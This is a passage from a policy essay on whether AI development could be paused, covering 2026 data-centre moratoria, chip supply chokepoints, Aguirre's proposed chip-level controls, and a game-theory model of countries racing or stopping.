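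Opinion among politicians changed quickly. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that four New Mexico legislators proposed a statewide data-centre moratorium in July and were told by colleagues that it was "dead on arrival". By September Deb Haaland, now the governor-elect, had made a moratorium part of her platform, and she has promised to order a pause on her first day in office. State legislatures had also been offering the industry less. Bernard (2026), who tracks data-centre bills for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that 11% of recent bills dealt with new or larger incentives, compared with 32% of those he had reviewed a year earlier.

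In the November elections, voters in 38 places voted on at least 41 local measures on data centres and approved nearly every moratorium, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. The data centres planned in these states could draw 158.6 gigawatts of electrical power, more than half of it in Texas.

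The effect on AI would be much smaller than that figure suggests. The governors have promised pauses only until new rules are ready, and another 56.7 gigawatts nationwide were less exposed because they were already under construction. Local governments also have a legal reason to prefer pauses to permanent bans. According to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent ban for illegally excluding a lawful use of land.

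*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the energy research company Rystad Energy, estimates that a renewed pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity. If the pauses lasted another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Rystad expects developers to add 121 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030, or about 30 a year, so the 7-gigawatt shortfall equals less than three months of construction. Rystad also finds that ordinary building delays already hold up far more capacity than the pauses would.

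Most of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity bills, water and the local environment. Junie Joseph, a Colorado legislator who is drafting a moratorium on the largest data centres, says the technology itself is not her concern. Such opponents might drop their objections if developers paid for their own power and used less water. A data centre can serve existing customers as well as train new models, so blocking one leaves less computing power for both, and the company decides which to cut.

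Some national campaigners do object to the technology. In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million. It models itself on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. In a September poll reported by AP, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Neither result shows that most people want a halt. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want only stricter safety tests, and the exit poll did not separate worries about AI from worries about electricity bills.

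### A break in the supply of chips

A break in the supply of chips is the clearest example of something that could affect nearly all AI developers at once, whereas laws and lawsuits would affect only some. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI. TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that the chips need. An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island could stop deliveries to almost every developer outside China. China would lose less because it makes some AI chips of its own.

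Trouble at one of these companies doesn't necessarily interrupt supply. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, according to Lau and colleagues. The board reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia's share price depends heavily on confidence in its leaders, but TSMC's factories can keep making Nvidia's chips without them.

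Existing chips would also go on working. Suppose that 5% of them failed each year. After five years of no new deliveries,

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

would still run, so people could keep using today's models.

Training at today's scale could continue too. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. One of Nvidia's older H100 chips manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and three months contain about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds. A run of 10²⁶ operations in three months would therefore need

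10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

That is less than 0.2% of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres in August 2026. Developers could train such models for years with the chips they have, but any further gains would have to come from better algorithms until the factories reopened.

### Could governments stop training and keep the tools?

AI still lacks two of the three features that Maas thought had helped past restraint. Developers can sell their current products while they work on stronger models, and several companies in two rival countries build those models, although they depend on far fewer chip factories. Maas's view of the third feature, public aversion, is out of date. The polls and ballot measures of 2026 show far more hostility than he could have seen when he wrote in 2022, though much of it is directed at data centres.

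Korzekwa also doubted that AI could be held back as nuclear power was. Neighbours can tell early when someone is building a nuclear power station, but a data centre that is training an AI model may look just like one that is updating a search engine. He added that the damage from most older technologies grew with the number of units, so a country with half as many reactors had roughly half the risk. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restrictions as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough. Scientists kept geoengineering taboo while few people worked on it, but many researchers have already built careers in AI.

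Anthony Aguirre thinks the scale of frontier training makes a halt possible. He is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI. In *Chapter 8* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) notes that developers know only one way to make powerful general AI, which is by running enormous computations on scarce and expensive chips. In one sense, he writes, it is easy not to do something so difficult. He wants governments to prohibit a runaway advance to superintelligence and manage existing general systems so people can keep using them.

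His plan relies on the chips, which he compares to enriched uranium because they are scarce, costly and hard to make. Software crosses borders easily and anyone can copy it, but inspectors can count hardware. Chipmakers could also build controls into it, much as phone makers already stop a stolen phone from working for a thief. Aguirre describes several:

- A chip could report its location and shut down in a forbidden place.
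- A chip could connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a group working together.
- A chip could perform a set number of operations and then stop until a regulator renewed its licence.

These controls partly answer Korzekwa, because a regulator would not need to work out what a data centre was for if its chips limited how many could work together and for how long. Nvidia has already announced a commercial version of one part of the plan, saying it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The rest would take years to spread through the world's data centres, because chips already installed would have to be adapted or replaced.

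Kaplan's figures expose a bigger weakness. A rule against training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Regulators could set a lower limit, but they would run into the problem that Erdil and Besiroglu foresaw, of having to watch ever smaller computers. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell 3-fold a year, the run that took 32,000 chips would need, five years later, only

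32,000 / 3⁵ ≈ 130 chips,

few enough for a small server room. A halt would probably slow this decline without ending it. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty. Much of its computing goes into having a model attempt tasks, which on the chips looks a lot like serving customers. Aguirre's plan could therefore stop the very largest runs more reliably than it could hold AI at a fixed level of ability.

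### Would a halt hand the lead to someone else?

Opponents of a halt often say that if one country stops, another will take the lead. Maas describes the same worry about companies, that careful developers who delay will leave the field to less scrupulous ones. The objection applies even to a halt that only covers training, since a country that keeps using today's models but stops training better ones could still fall behind.

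Aguirre accepts the point about a single country, because he thinks competition makes it very hard for anyone to stop alone and developers could get round a local ban by moving. Governments would therefore have to stop the companies and then agree to stop one another. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation on testing AI models, especially with China. Testing would require much less of governments than a halt, but inspectors with access to other countries' models might later be able to check that a halt was being observed.

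Whether such an agreement could last depends on what each side expects superintelligence to do. In an invented example with two countries, a country gains 10 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, loses 5 if its rival does, and loses 100 if whoever builds it loses control. The chance of losing control is q. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so each gains 2.5 on average if the winner keeps control.

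| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 0 | −5(1 − q) − 100q |
| We race | 10(1 − q) − 100q | 2.5(1 − q) − 100q |

If the rival races, racing is always the better choice in this example, which is the objection. If the rival stops, racing is the better choice only when q is below about 9%. Between roughly 2.4% and 9%, both countries would do better if both stopped, but each would gain by cheating, so a treaty would need inspections and penalties. Above 9%, neither would want to cheat as long as it was sure the other had stopped. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. If leaders in both countries thought the chance of losing control was similar, proof that the other side had stopped would be enough to keep each from racing.

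The objection also depends on the assumption that a second competitor makes the race no more dangerous. Suppose instead that a lone developer has a 10% chance of losing control, but two rivals in a hurry have a 20% chance. If the rival races, stopping then scores −14.5 and racing scores −18, so a country would do better to stop even if it could not persuade its rival to. The result depends on the invented numbers, but it shows that the two sides need to argue about whether the danger comes mainly from a hostile government's control of AI, which is a reason to race, or from haste, which is a reason not to.

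The United States could also try to slow China down while slowing itself. It already limits exports of advanced chips, and a bill before Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced ones or giving it remote access to them. Enforcement has been uneven. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of that model. Export controls may also make a treaty harder to reach, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and to doubt American motives.

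A leader can pause briefly without any agreement. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. A country with a lead of that size could stop for a few months and perhaps still be level with its rivals when it resumed. To stop for ten years, it would need its rivals to stop too.
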